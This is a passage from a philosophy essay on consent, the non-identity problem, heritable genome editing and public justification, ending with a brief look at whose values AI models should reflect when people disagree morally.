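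Most replies reject the fifth step. Meijers describes philosophers who count people as harmed if they live below some decent level, whether or not they could have lived above it. If that level is 50, depletion harms all 10 million people. This view fits our reaction to the case, but it would also allow a government to choose lives at 60 over lives at 80 for no good reason, since both are above the line. It also seems to imply that most parents in history harmed their children by having them, because few people before modern medicine reached a level we would now call decent.

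Parfit thought that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. If the same number of people will live either way, an outcome is worse if the people who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This seems the best answer to the depletion case, but it is harder to apply when the numbers differ, as they nearly always do, because someone then has to weigh how many people live against how well they live.

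Parfit's answer also makes the case against depletion independent of anyone's consent. A critic who relies on it can object that a better future was available without speaking for the people who will live in the worse one. By the same reasoning, a government that chooses saving does not gain the permission of the people who will exist as a result.

### Permission from people who had no alternative

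A government that prefers to deplete resources may say that future people would have agreed to it. Parfit considered a version of this defence, suggesting that even if people have a right to a certain standard of living, someone whose only alternative was never to exist would waive it.

Demos Journal's *On Moral Obligations to Future Generations* (2017) presents two replies. In James Woodward's example, someone enslaves an impoverished person who ends up better off overall and has no regrets, but the enslaver has still violated her right to freedom. Jeffrey Reiman argues that a waiver given to avoid not existing should be treated like one given under duress.

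Neither comparison quite fits the woman who scores 10. A robber who demands your money or your life could let you keep both, but the government could not have given her a life that scores 80. Woodward's slave existed before she was enslaved and had freedom to lose. So these replies do not show that the woman has a complaint against the government.

A future person's agreement would be worth very little as permission. If asked whether she prefers her life to no life at all, she will say yes as long as her life is worth living, whether her quality of life scores 80 or 1. Depletion and saving both pass this test easily, so hypothetical consent gives the government no reason to choose depletion over saving. An unconscious patient's doctor, by contrast, is comparing two futures for the same woman, and may find that she would have refused the treatment.

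Lack of regret is even weaker evidence. Hardly any European alive today would exist if the First World War had not happened, since it changed who met whom in every country that fought. Most Europeans are glad to be alive, and some are so glad that they could not sincerely wish history had gone differently. They need not think the governments of 1914 were right. Similarly, a woman who had a son at fourteen may be unable to wish he had never been born, and still advise her niece to wait.

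### When every policy produces its own supporters

People living under depletion could at least say the government should have saved for the sake of others. If deciders shape what people value, those people may not make even this criticism.

Suppose the settlement's founders are choosing between common ownership of land (policy A) and private estates (policy B). They know that children mostly come to approve of the system they grow up with. The table shows what the founders might expect.

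| | People who grow up under A | People who grow up under B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of A, common land | 90% | 10% |
| Approve of B, private estates | 10% | 90% |

Only one of these populations will ever exist. Whether the founders choose A or B, they can expect 90% of the settlers to endorse the choice. A founder who promises to do whatever later generations will approve of can therefore choose either. Raising the figure for A to 95% would hardly help to decide between them, because a school that discouraged awkward questions could easily account for the difference, and a sufficiently determined dictator could raise it to 100%.

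Later rejection can still count against a policy. Communist governments in eastern Europe had four decades to teach children to support them, and in 1989 huge crowds rejected them anyway. People who dislike a system that formed them probably have a good reason, so their disapproval is stronger evidence than their approval would be.

A similar problem affects decisions about heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that descendants can inherit. *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing* (2025) notes that regulators consider what the public thinks today, but future generations may judge the same technology by different moral standards. Judging by the table, those standards may depend partly on whether we permit the technology, so even a perfect forecast of future opinion might not settle what we should do.

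In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined how circumstances shape what people want. The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people, without noticing, stop wanting what they cannot have. He used this idea to object to utilitarians, who often measure a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If those wants have shrunk to fit a bad situation, satisfying them does not show that the situation is good.

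Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city. If she then moves back and soon prefers the village again, her preferences are probably adapting to her circumstances. If she still prefers the city, she may have learned something by living in both.

The fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but a settler who grew up with common land may never have wanted an estate, so she may have no earlier preference to suppress. Nor can we dismiss her approval merely because her upbringing caused it, since everyone's opinions have causes. It matters more whether she would change her mind if she learned that the alternative was better.

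The founders could improve the test by keeping common land in some districts and private estates in others, so that settlers could compare them. A thousand young adults from each kind of district could spend five years in the other, hear the best case against the system they grew up with, and then say which they prefer. If both groups preferred common land, that would be real evidence for it. If each group preferred its new system, people would be adapting to wherever they lived. If each preferred its old one, the experiment would not settle the matter, because either five years was too short to overcome an upbringing or the two systems might be about equally good.

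Such a test is limited because a visitor of twenty-five does not learn what it is like to grow up in a place, and the founders still decide which systems get a district. The test also requires the alternative to remain available, which the water system would prevent. Even a clear result would come too late to authorise the founders' original choice, though it could justify later settlers in keeping the system.

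### Shiffrin and the falling gold

Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher, asked in 1999 when one person may presume another's consent to being harmed. Suppose a rescuer finds an unconscious woman in a burning car and has to break her arm to pull her out. He may do it because the fire would harm her far more.

Shiffrin contrasts rescue with a more unusual case. A rich man lives on an island and wants to share his gold with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He has no way to ask them, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man admits that he is better off overall with the money, but he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk. Shiffrin thinks he has a serious complaint.

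Both victims have a broken arm, and both gain overall. For Shiffrin, the difference is that the rescuer prevents a greater harm, while the gold is a pure benefit, which means a good that does not prevent or remove any harm. She argues that hypothetical consent can justify harming someone to save her from a greater harm, but not to give her a pure benefit, however large.

Having a child looks more like dropping gold than like a rescue. Every life contains pain, illness, loss and death, but a couple who do not have a child have not failed to save anyone. Shiffrin adds that some of life's harms are very severe and that the child cannot escape them without great hardship. The parents also cannot guess whether the child would consent from what that particular person wants, as a doctor can with an unconscious patient.

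Shiffrin concluded that even ordinary parents impose serious burdens on their children without consent, and may owe them something for it. She did not conclude that nobody may have children.

Critics have questioned whether parents harm a child by conceiving her. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser considers accounts like Shiffrin's, on which one person can harm another without making her worse off overall. These accounts may explain how a risky energy policy harms people whom its radiation later reaches, but Hanser doubts they show that parents harm a disabled child by conceiving her. The radiation makes people ill who already exist when it reaches them, whereas the parents do nothing to the child except bring her into existence.

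The gold case may also be persuasive partly because of details that don't apply to having children. We naturally think the rich man should have left the gold on a beach, but parents have no such alternative. If dropping the gold were the only way to deliver it, and the chance of injury were tiny, doing so would seem much less objectionable.

The line between preventing harm and giving a benefit is also blurred. Teaching a child to read could count as giving her a benefit or as saving her from illiteracy. Shiffrin can answer that a child who never learns to read will be badly off, while nobody is badly off because they were never conceived. That is a good answer, but it makes the argument stronger about creating people than about raising them.

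Someone who is confident that ordinary couples may have children can accept much of this. Their permission probably depends on things like whether they can give the child a decent start and will look after her, not on her imagined consent. Shiffrin's distinction is still useful to the settlement's founders, because it lets them presume consent to the burden of a flood wall, which prevents harm, but not to common ownership as a way of making life better.

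### Feinberg and the open future

Children, unlike future people, already exist, but they can't yet consent to most of what adults do to them. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed their position in a 1980 essay on the child's right to an open future. Some rights, such as the right to choose a religion, are rights only an adult can use. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust", which adults look after until the child can use them. Other people can violate them while the child is still young. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a later essay about his argument, repeats his example of cutting off a child's legs, which violates her right to walk in the future.

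He applied the idea to *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen, but the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents, members of a strict Christian farming community, to take theirs out after the eighth grade. Feinberg thought education should send a child into the adult world with as many opportunities as possible. A boy who leaves school at fourteen can easily become an Amish farmer but will find it much harder to become an engineer.

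The Amish baptise people only when they are old enough to choose it, and many communities first give teenagers some freedom to see the outside world. Most go on to join the church. This resembles endorsing a way of life after seeing the alternative, and it deserves some weight. But a young man with eight years of schooling is not comparing the two lives on equal terms, especially if he would lose much of his contact with his family by leaving.

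Feinberg's standard also has problems. Nobody can keep every option open for a child, because she cannot learn to swim during the hours she spends practising the violin. A child whose parents refuse to commit her to anything may miss goods that require an early commitment, such as growing up in a close religious community. *No right to an open future* argues that there is no compelling case for a distinctive right of this kind, and that the sound claims people make in its name rest on the child's interests or on other rights. That seems correct, since we can object to cutting off a child's legs without appealing to a special right. The comparison with a trustee is still helpful, because a trustee has power over someone else's property only in order to hand it over in good condition.

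Feinberg also noticed that his view was circular. Parents should raise a child in a way that suits who she is, but how they raise her helps determine who she is. He answered that children are born with tendencies of their own. A toddler may be sociable or solitary, her parents respond to that, and she gradually takes a larger part in forming herself.

This answer is sensible for ordinary families, but it would be less help if parents also chose the child's tendencies. If they had selected their daughter's genes to make her sociable, raising her to suit her nature would mean following their own plan. People have used the open future to argue against cloning and genetic engineering, but *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006) reports no consensus on whether such a child's autonomy would be at risk.

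### Habermas on designed children

In 2001, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that genetic design would wrong children in a way that even an overbearing upbringing does not. The argument appeared in English in *The Future of Human Nature* (Habermas, 2003). He worried less about governments breeding citizens than about what he called liberal eugenics, in which parents buy genetic improvements for their children. Its defenders point out that parents already pay for tutors, training programmes and sometimes growth hormones, and ask why genes should be different.

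Habermas answers that upbringing takes place through communication. Parents who want their daughter to become a doctor have to tell her so, and they have reasons that she can question. At first she may be too young to understand those reasons, but at sixteen she can look back, decide that her parents were wrong and break away. She cannot argue this way with a genetic program, which Habermas calls "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact".

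He also objects to the relationship that design would create. Children usually outgrow their dependence on their parents and can meet them as equals once they are adults, but a designed person can never change places with the person who designed her. Each couple would hold over their own child the power that Lewis feared in his conditioners.

Habermas makes an exception for preventing extreme evils that practically everyone would want to avoid. A doctor who treats an embryo for a terrible disease can think of it as a future patient and assume that this person will later approve of the treatment. This is close to Shiffrin's limit on hypothetical consent, but Habermas permits more medical intervention, since he counts a stronger immune system and a longer life as goals consistent with healing.

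He also does not think a democratic vote could remove the objection. A law that committed citizens to improvements beyond preventing what people agree are evils would interfere with their private lives, and a law that only allowed parents to design their children would leave those parents responsible for their choices.

One common reply is that genes do not fix anyone's aims. A son whose parents gave him an excellent ear for music may still prefer football. Habermas anticipated this and said that his argument did not assume that genes determine a life. His concern is that the son discovers that someone else intended him to be musical. Habermas admits that people might get used to this, and that a boy may gladly adopt the talent as his own. But he argues that some people will reject the aims behind their design and be unable to undo it.

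This position is weaker than he suggests. The boy can still answer his parents by telling them they were wrong to want a violinist. He cannot remove the gene, but some results of upbringing are permanent too, such as a first language or the effects of going hungry as a baby. Some genetic differences also hardly matter. If the main harm came from finding out about the design, parents could prevent it by lying, as Doris Buck's doctors did.

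The argument is much more convincing about genetic changes that would weaken a child's ability to object. If parents could make their daughter unusually compliant, they would damage the capacity Habermas relies on when he says that a sixteen-year-old can contest her upbringing. A school that punished every question might do the same without changing her genes. His objection should therefore apply to both, to the extent that each makes a person less able to reject what was done to her.

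Another reply is that nobody consents to the genes they inherit by chance, so a designed child has consented to no less than anyone else. Habermas thinks there is still a difference, because people's sense of freedom may depend on having a beginning that no other person controlled. A man may get the same job through a lottery or through a patron, but only the patron can demand loyalty in return. This is a reason to worry about giving parents more control, though it does not show that people consent to the genes they get by chance.

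Chance also stops being neutral once parents can safely prevent a disease, because declining to prevent it is a decision about their child. A child dying of an inherited disease does not benefit from the fact that nobody intended it. Habermas partly accepts that declining is a decision, since he says that genetic choices can create the new relationship by omission as well as by action.

The non-identity problem complicates the designed child's complaint too. If her parents picked her embryo from ten, they did not alter her, and without their choice she would probably not exist. If they edited the embryo, she may be able to say they should have left her as she was. But editing requires in vitro fertilisation, so if they would otherwise have conceived naturally, they would have had a different child. Many objections to designing children therefore have to be about the parents' power or motives,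 because the child has not lost a better life she could have had.

### Heritable editing in 2026

Genetic design is closer to possible now than when Habermas wrote. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he said he had edited to resist HIV, and the following year he was sentenced to three years in prison. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two recent studies of base editing, a more precise technique that can change a single letter of DNA. Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge used it to study a gene important in early development. Dietrich Egli's team at Columbia used it on one gene that affects cholesterol and another that affects fetal haemoglobin. Base editing damaged chromosomes less than older methods did, but both teams still found unintended changes, and in some embryos the edit had not reached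 every cell.

That last problem is difficult to solve. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), testing a few cells cannot show that all the others are correct, and testing every cell would destroy the embryo. The university also reports that no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing. Hunt counts 70 countries that forbid it, while an earlier survey, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited it, five of them with exceptions. South Africa withdrew a section on the subject from its research guidelines in 2025 after criticism, and a national meeting in October 2026 did not decide whether to allow it.

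Some companies want to move faster on heritable genome editing. In response to reports of their efforts, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated a call for a ten-year moratorium by three scientific and industry bodies. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also argue for waiting at least ten years, partly because the medical need is so small.

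They have a good case that editing is rarely needed. If both parents carry cystic fibrosis, each conception has a 75% chance of producing a child without the disease, and doctors can test embryos and transfer an unaffected one. Only in very rare cases would every embryo inherit a disorder. So without editing, parents can usually avoid the extreme evils for which Habermas would presume consent, although they do so by having a different child.

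A genetic edit against high cholesterol is a harder case, because it would protect against a common cause of death but wouldn't prevent an immediate disaster. Habermas might well allow it as a general benefit to health. But Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist whom Hunt quotes, points out that medicines may completely treat the resulting heart problems by the time the edited child is old enough to develop them. If so, it would be better to wait, because the child could then make her own decision about treatment.

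*Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports an argument by the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan that emerging ways to reverse inherited edits undermine the traditional case for banning them. A reliable method would answer part of Habermas's objection, since a person who disliked her parents' choice could undo it. Reversal would work better for cholesterol than for temperament, because a woman who switches off a gene at twenty may change her future risk of heart disease but cannot change how her brain developed as she grew up.

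## From 1987: legitimate decisions when reasonable people disagree

Better safety data would settle part of the argument over heritable genome editing. But even if an edit were perfectly safe, some people would object to it because they think parents should accept the child they get, others would think it cruel to withhold it, and legislators would still have to decide whether to allow it. From the late 1980s, several philosophers asked what could entitle a government to act on one side's moral view when reasonable people hold the other, and many of them concluded that it was not enough for the view to be correct.

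### Nagel on belief and force

Suppose a Catholic government is considering a ban on Protestant worship, and a fair-minded official asks himself how he would like it if someone did that to him. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (1987), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel points out that the answer depends on how the ban is described. He gives five descriptions of such a ban, all of which the official would consider true.

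1. It saves Protestants and others from damnation.
2. It promotes the true faith.
3. It promotes the Catholic faith.
4. It prevents Protestants from practising their religion.
5. It prevents people from doing something they want to do.

Protestants will deny the first two descriptions. They will agree that the ban promotes Catholicism but see no value in that. Everyone can accept the fifth, but many people deny that getting what you want is good in itself. Only the fourth describes the ban in words both sides accept and names something both sides would mind. Nagel thinks the official should judge the ban by that description.

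The official may answer that he would mind being unable to worship only because his religion is the true one. Nagel replies that the official must then show others how its being true differs from his believing it. If he can't, he is in practice appealing to his own belief, and nobody would grant everyone else a general right to enforce their beliefs. Locke's argument from symmetry relied on how often rulers would enforce the wrong religion, but Nagel's doesn't require the official to doubt his religion, because using force requires a better justification than believing something does.

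Nagel proposes two tests for that justification. The official must be able to give others the grounds of his view, so that they can judge it on the same basis. He must also expect to find some specific error in the evidence or reasoning of those who disagree, beyond their failure to see the truth. An engineer who wants a flood wall can hand over her measurements, and if a settler disputes them, she can look for the mistake. A prophet who says God told him to build it can report his revelation but can't give it to anyone else.

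Grounds can pass these tests without persuading everyone. Nagel thinks that in most disputes about welfare or defence, people judge differently reasons that everyone can examine, so a majority may act on its view. He thinks the state should avoid imposing a view on abortion, sexual conduct and the killing of animals for food, because he thinks the arguments about them end in personal conviction. He makes an exception for nuclear deterrence and the death penalty, because citizens can't decide those individually.

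He admits that the line is vague, but it has a more serious problem. To someone who thinks a pig's life matters as much as a child's, leaving meat to each diner's conscience looks like leaving human sacrifice to the priest's conscience. The state can treat eating meat as a matter of individual conduct only if it has already decided that the pig is not a victim in the relevant sense, which is what the two sides disagree about.

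### Rawls's principle of legitimacy

John Rawls addressed the same problem in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In a passage that Understanding Society's *Rawls on political liberalism* (2011) quotes, he treats a variety of reasonable but incompatible doctrines as "the normal result" of people using their reason under free institutions. Two people can disagree about God or the good life without either being stupid or dishonest, because the evidence on such hard questions is complicated, they weigh the same considerations differently, and they have lived different lives.

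Rawls concluded that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse. He hoped they would endorse them partly for reasons of their own. A Baptist may support religious liberty because she thinks God wants willing worshippers, and an atheist because he wants churches to leave him alone. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, in which each side tolerates the other only until it is strong enough to impose its own views.

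Rawls also described how people on the losing side see those in power. In lines reproduced in Pomona College's *Public Reason* (2006), he wrote that people who insist on what they take to be true when they hold power "seem to others simply to insist on their own beliefs". The same course notes raise the question of whether anyone who accepts this must become tolerant. They need not, because a zealot can agree that she looks like a bully to reasonable people and carry on, caring more about their souls than about their opinion of her. So disagreement alone doesn't establish Rawls's principle. He also needs the moral premise that citizens owe one another, as equals, reasons that they can accept.

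### "What makes you boss?"

The zealot may still feel that knowing the truth gives her some right to act on it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund examines what that thought requires by setting out the case for rule by those who know best, which he calls epistocracy. The argument goes roughly like this.

1. Some political decisions really are better than others.
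2. A few people know better than the rest which ones they are.
3. **The missing step:** people who know better what everyone should do have a right to rule the others.
4. So those few people have a right to rule.

People who argue this way usually defend the first two claims and go straight to the conclusion. Estlund accepts the first two, at least for the sake of argument, but rejects the third. He also used this argument in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought that voters knew too little economics. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund applies the third claim to religion. If knowing best gave people a right to rule, we could settle whether Catholics had that right just by finding out whether Catholicism was true. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was true.

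Estlund replaces the missing step with a requirement that any authority over others have a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, but many mistaken ones do. He thinks any claim that one group of citizens is politically wiser than another will fail this test. Suppose someone proposes extra votes for graduates. Race, class and sex have affected who gets a degree, and even if researchers correct for these, a sensible person may suspect a bias nobody has found yet. Her suspicion may be wrong, but it is a reasonable ground for refusing to treat graduates as her superiors.

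Caplan answered, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a better claim than "because there are more of us". The challenge is fair, since a majority also rules people who never agreed to it. Estlund replies that an equal vote needs less justification because it doesn't rank anyone's judgment above anyone else's. That is true, but it doesn't show that majorities may rule, because his own default is that nobody has authority when a justification fails. He therefore also needs to claim that people must have some way of making joint decisions.

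*Political authority and expertise* resists the experts on another ground, that reliable expertise is often missing on complex political issues. *Authority and Expertise* rejects Estlund's special requirement and argues that an expert's authority is supposed to make up for her followers' unreliability, so it fails if following her exposes them to much the same problem. Settlers who can't tell a sound flood wall from a bad one may still recognise a good engineer by the walls she has built, but they have no similar record for identifying an expert on justice.

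### Acceptable laws or fair votes

Rawls and Estlund both require some form of public justification, meaning that everyone subject to a law could reasonably accept the case for it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thought this required too much agreement. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argued that reasonable people disagree about justice as much as they do about religion, yet still need to act together. A majority vote lets them do so while giving each person's opinion the most weight it can have if all opinions count equally. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), defended democracy as a way for people to see that their society treats them as equals. He also thought a majority loses its authority if it takes away some people's votes or basic liberties.

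The two answers can conflict. Suppose the settlement has 1,000 adults and no land law. The shepherds want common land, and the growers want private estates. The traders would rather deal with a single land office, but they prefer any law to the present uncertainty. A third proposal would keep the pastures common and let families own their orchards.

| Ranking | Shepherds (400) | Growers (350) | Traders (250) |
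|---|---|---|---|
| First | Common land | Private estates | Common land |
| Second | Mixed system | Mixed system | Mixed system |
| Third | No land law | No land law | Private estates |
| Last | Private estates | Common land | No land law |

In a vote, common land beats every alternative by 650 to 350. On the second view, the result is legitimate if everyone had an equal say and the growers keep their votes and liberties.

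Gerald Gaus, an American philosopher whose version of public justification differs from Rawls's, would compare each proposal with having no law on the matter. The growers would rather have no law than lose the orchards they planted, so they have sufficient reason to reject common land. The shepherds reject private estates in the same way. The mixed system is the only one that everyone prefers to no law, although nobody ranks it first. The groups can have different reasons for accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* compares this with a trade in which one person swaps apples for another's bananas, and each has their own reason to trade.

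Rawls might give a third verdict and let the vote stand, if the land law concerns neither the essentials of a constitution nor basic questions of justice. Those are the matters to which he applied his requirement. Other writers apply the requirement to every coercive law, which makes it much more demanding.

The mixed system seems the better outcome, because the growers would lose so much under common land. But a small change in the example makes public justification look worse. Suppose the growers have already fenced the best fields and would now rather have no law than the mixed system. Then no proposal passes, and the 350 growers keep the land they grabbed because the other 650 people can't justify a law to them. Gaus replied to this kind of objection that people usually prefer an imperfect rule to none. That is plausible for a rule against theft, which nearly everyone needs, but much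 less plausible for a rule that redistributes land, because the landholders can do very well without one.

Estlund uses a coin toss to show the problem with relying on fairness alone. Tossing a coin to decide between two proposals gives everyone an equal chance of affecting the result, because nobody has any. If fairness were all that mattered, a toss would be as good as an election and would cost less. Waldron can answer that a vote respects people by taking their opinions into account, which a coin toss doesn't do. But it would be odd to care so much about people's opinions if we thought they were no more likely than a coin to pick the better proposal.

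Estlund combines the two approaches. He argues that democratic laws bind people because democracy finds good decisions more reliably than chance, and more reliably than any other procedure that everyone qualified could accept. He compares it to a jury trial, which has some authority even when the verdict is wrong, because it is fair and includes evidence and cross-examination. A jailer who believes a convict is innocent should therefore not release him, even if the jailer is right. For similar reasons, the growers could have a duty, within limits, to obey a mistaken land law. They would have a stronger complaint if the same 650 people outvoted them on everything.

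### Truth, the reasonable and self-defeat

Joseph Raz rejected the idea that political philosophy can put truth aside. In a 1990 article, he criticised Nagel and also Rawls, who had declined to claim that his own theory of justice was true. Raz argued that anyone who recommends a theory of justice recommends it as true or sound, since there would otherwise be no reason to follow it. Even someone who supports a theory only because it will keep the peace must believe that peace is worth having. *Toleration and the character of pluralism* describes how Raz justified political principles by appeal to personal autonomy, a value he took to be true, regardless of what the people subject to those principles might believe.

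Estlund concedes that he is relying on a truth, which is that justifications must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. He calls this "as lovable a truth as any other." His concession avoids the charge of inconsistency and narrows the dispute to which truths a government may act on. Raz would let it act on more of them, but he then has trouble explaining religious liberty to a monk who has vowed obedience and thinks autonomy overrated. The monk might prefer the reason Nagel offers, which doesn't depend on valuing autonomy. However, in 1991 Nagel gave up his argument about seeing one's beliefs from outside, so that reason needs some other support.

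David Enoch, who defends hypothetical consent much more cautiously than most, thinks that requiring laws to be acceptable to all reasonable people depends almost entirely on what "reasonable" means. In the ordinary sense of the word, plenty of reasonable people reject liberal principles, and hardly any law will be acceptable to all of them. If it means people who already believe that citizens are free and equal and owe one another acceptable reasons, the agreement comes from choosing who counts. A government that faces 300 objectors among 1,000 citizens can call them unreasonable and announce that the other 700 agree unanimously. Even Forst, a sympathetic reader, says in *Political Liberalism*, an essay on Rawls's book of that name, that the Kantian part of the theory rests mostly on the term "reasonable".

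Defenders answer that every theory has to disqualify somebody, or a Nazi could veto laws against murder. Estlund adds that nobody should draw the line to ensure that some justification passes. This is a useful safeguard. A settlement could decide in advance to discount anyone who wants to enslave his neighbours, and still have to answer the growers. Enoch is right, though, that agreement among the reasonable is not independent evidence for the values used to select them. He also objects to Gaus asking what people would accept if they reasoned somewhat better. A woman under arrest may not feel any freer when told that she would approve if she were better informed.

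Another objection is that public justification defeats itself. It requires every exercise of power to have a justification that all reasonable people can accept, but some reasonable people, including Raz, reject this requirement. A government that enforces it therefore seems to violate it.

One reply is that the requirement applies to laws, not to the moral principles by which we judge them. Nagel similarly says that liberalism would be unintelligible if it had to be impartial between itself and its rivals. Estlund argues instead that the requirement can pass its own test. It can if views that reject it don't count as qualified, but then Enoch's complaint applies again. The problem may look worst for Gaus's side, because they let people object on the basis of their own values and standards. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public* argues that they can answer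 the charge of inconsistency.

The first reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't help the believer who loses an established church to a principle she has never accepted. She may wonder how this differs from losing it to someone else's religion. Waldron's approach wouldn't help her either, because people also disagree about voting rules, and if they vote on which rule to use, they need a rule for that vote. So both approaches ultimately rest on a moral claim that some sensible people deny. The requirement is best understood as a demanding standard that its defenders have to argue for, like any other moral view, and governing by it still means taking sides.

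### When future people join the public

The encyclopedia entry notes that theorists of public justification tend to leave out future generations. Leaving them out is convenient but hard to defend when a law will govern them too. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) point out that citizens today often haven't consented to, voted for or agreed with policies meant to help people in the distant future. But if legitimacy also depends on those later people, some of the same policies might be required.

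A few policies are easy to justify to either group. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that efforts to prevent human extinction may be one example, since the risks also threaten people now alive. Land law is harder to justify, because later settlers' views will depend partly on which law the founders choose.

The founders probably couldn't justify any law to everyone who could ever live under it, because those people's reasonable views could vary so much that someone would object. So the founders might count only the people who will exist if they adopt the law. In the earlier example, 90% of settlers approve of whichever land system they grow up with, so both systems pass a majority test. If the other 10% are reasonable and would rather have no law, both systems fail Gaus's test, which gives the founders a reason to raise children who never think of objecting.

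Rawls's account of disagreement suggests a better approach. If free institutions normally lead people to different views, a generation that agreed about everything would be a sign that schools had indoctrinated people or police had suppressed dissent. The founders should then ask whether their charter would be acceptable to people with the variety of opinions that would develop if nobody steered them. This stops the founders from treating the approval of people they trained to support the charter as proof that it is legitimate. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody must decide today what a free upbringing is, and a devout family and a secular one will describe it differently.

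A fair vote also excludes people who will be born in 200 years. Representatives could speak for them, but the living would choose those representatives. Waldron's view works best when each generation can vote in its turn. The growers who lose on land this year can campaign to change the law, and so can their grandchildren. But if the majority votes to build the water system that would make common land permanent, later settlers won't be able to change that decision. It won't help them that the vote was fair among the 1,000 people who made it.

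Some people may think legitimacy should matter less when the whole future is at stake. Schmidt and Barrett discuss Ross Mittiga's argument that in an emergency, which climate change might be, a state may legitimately use powers it normally may not. They reply that most theorists think a government can lose legitimacy by behaving very badly but can't gain it by doing enough good. They also warn that a permanent emergency could entrench bad values or a totalitarian government. That warning seems right, especially because the long-term future will always be important, so an emergency declared to protect it would have no obvious end.

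### Regulating genome editing

Nagel applied his view to medicine in *Moral Epistemology*, where he says that a person may properly act on some grounds for a moral belief that are unsuitable for justifying official action. A couple may refuse to edit an embryo because they think editing is playing God. On Nagel's tests, a legislature may not ban editing for that reason, since it can't give unbelievers the grounds for the belief, but it may ban editing on evidence that the procedure damages chromosomes, because anyone can inspect that evidence.

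Public justification is less clear about who has to justify what. If "no law" leaves clinics free to edit embryos, a ban is the coercion that needs a justification, and parents who want an edit can object to the ban. But the future child can't decline the edit, and if the edit imposes something on the child, the parents can hardly claim the liberty people have over their own lives. Before applying Gaus's comparison with having no law, we therefore have to decide whether editing a child is more like choosing one's own diet or operating on a stranger.

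Cavaliere, Devolder and Giubilini (2019), in *Regulating Genome Editing*, ask what a government should do while people still disagree about the ethics. They mention genetically modified food as a warning, since critics say governments and scientists dismissed the public's worries and lost its trust.

They first consider an approach they call elitist, based on the psychologist Joshua Greene's account of moral judgment. Greene thinks people usually judge by quick intuitions, which differ between moral communities, but can also reason slowly. If they did, he argues, they could agree on a common standard that counts everyone's happiness equally. Experts would then work out which regulations produce the most happiness. This approach again relies on hypothetical consent, with utilitarians deciding what people would agree to. Cavaliere and colleagues object that it leaves out most of the people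 the rules affect, which is undemocratic and may lose the experts the public's trust. Estlund could add that even experts who got the calculation right would still need the missing step.

The opposite approach puts the public in charge. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis wants a broad consensus with participants from around the world. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy, and her colleagues object that experts decide in advance which questions the public may discuss. Cavaliere and colleagues think wide participation is more likely to produce fragmentation than consensus, and that an apparent consensus can hide that some people couldn't speak. They also worry that participants may base their decisions on false beliefs.

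Their own proposal, "enlightened democracy", has members of the public deliberate with help from experts. Participants must learn the basic facts about editing, understand how it would affect one another, and give other people's wishes the same weight as their own. This is meant to replace their "raw" preferences with "tutored" ones. A man who opposes editing because he thinks it always changes a child's personality would learn that it doesn't. He might still oppose it because he dislikes the idea of parents choosing.

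This is a sensible way to remove factual mistakes and bring out objections that experts have missed, but it answers only part of the question. Cavaliere and colleagues accept that some disagreement will remain, and they leave open how to put the proposal into practice. If 60 members of a panel of 100 favour a cautious licence and 40 favour a ban, someone still has to choose between following the majority and looking for a rule that both groups can accept. Participants must also agree to give everyone's wishes equal weight, which already commits them to something close to Greene's impartial standard. A parent who thinks she owes more to her own child may reasonably refuse.

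The people with most at stake will also be absent. A panel could include adults with inherited diseases, who know more than most about what an edit might prevent, but not the edited child or her descendants. Parliament could put a time limit on either a ban or a licence. Lifting a ban would let later parents choose editing, but withdrawing a licence would not change the genes that people had already inherited. Anyone who wants later generations to have a fair vote therefore has a reason to begin cautiously, though it has to be weighed against the harm to children born with a preventable disease in the meantime.

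### The values of AI models

Companies that build widely used AI models face this problem when they decide how a model should answer moral questions. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, examine three methods: collecting moral judgments from a crowd, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to follow a written list of principles. They argue that none of these gives someone who reasonably disagrees a good reason to accept the model's answer on a controversial question. The crowd may be wrong, and nobody authorised the raters or the people who wrote the principles to decide for everyone else.

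OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is an example of a company setting the terms. OpenAI revised it in October 2026. Developers and users can customise the models' behaviour, but only within boundaries that OpenAI sets. Publishing the document lets people criticise it, which is better than keeping the rules secret, but it doesn't give them a vote on those boundaries.

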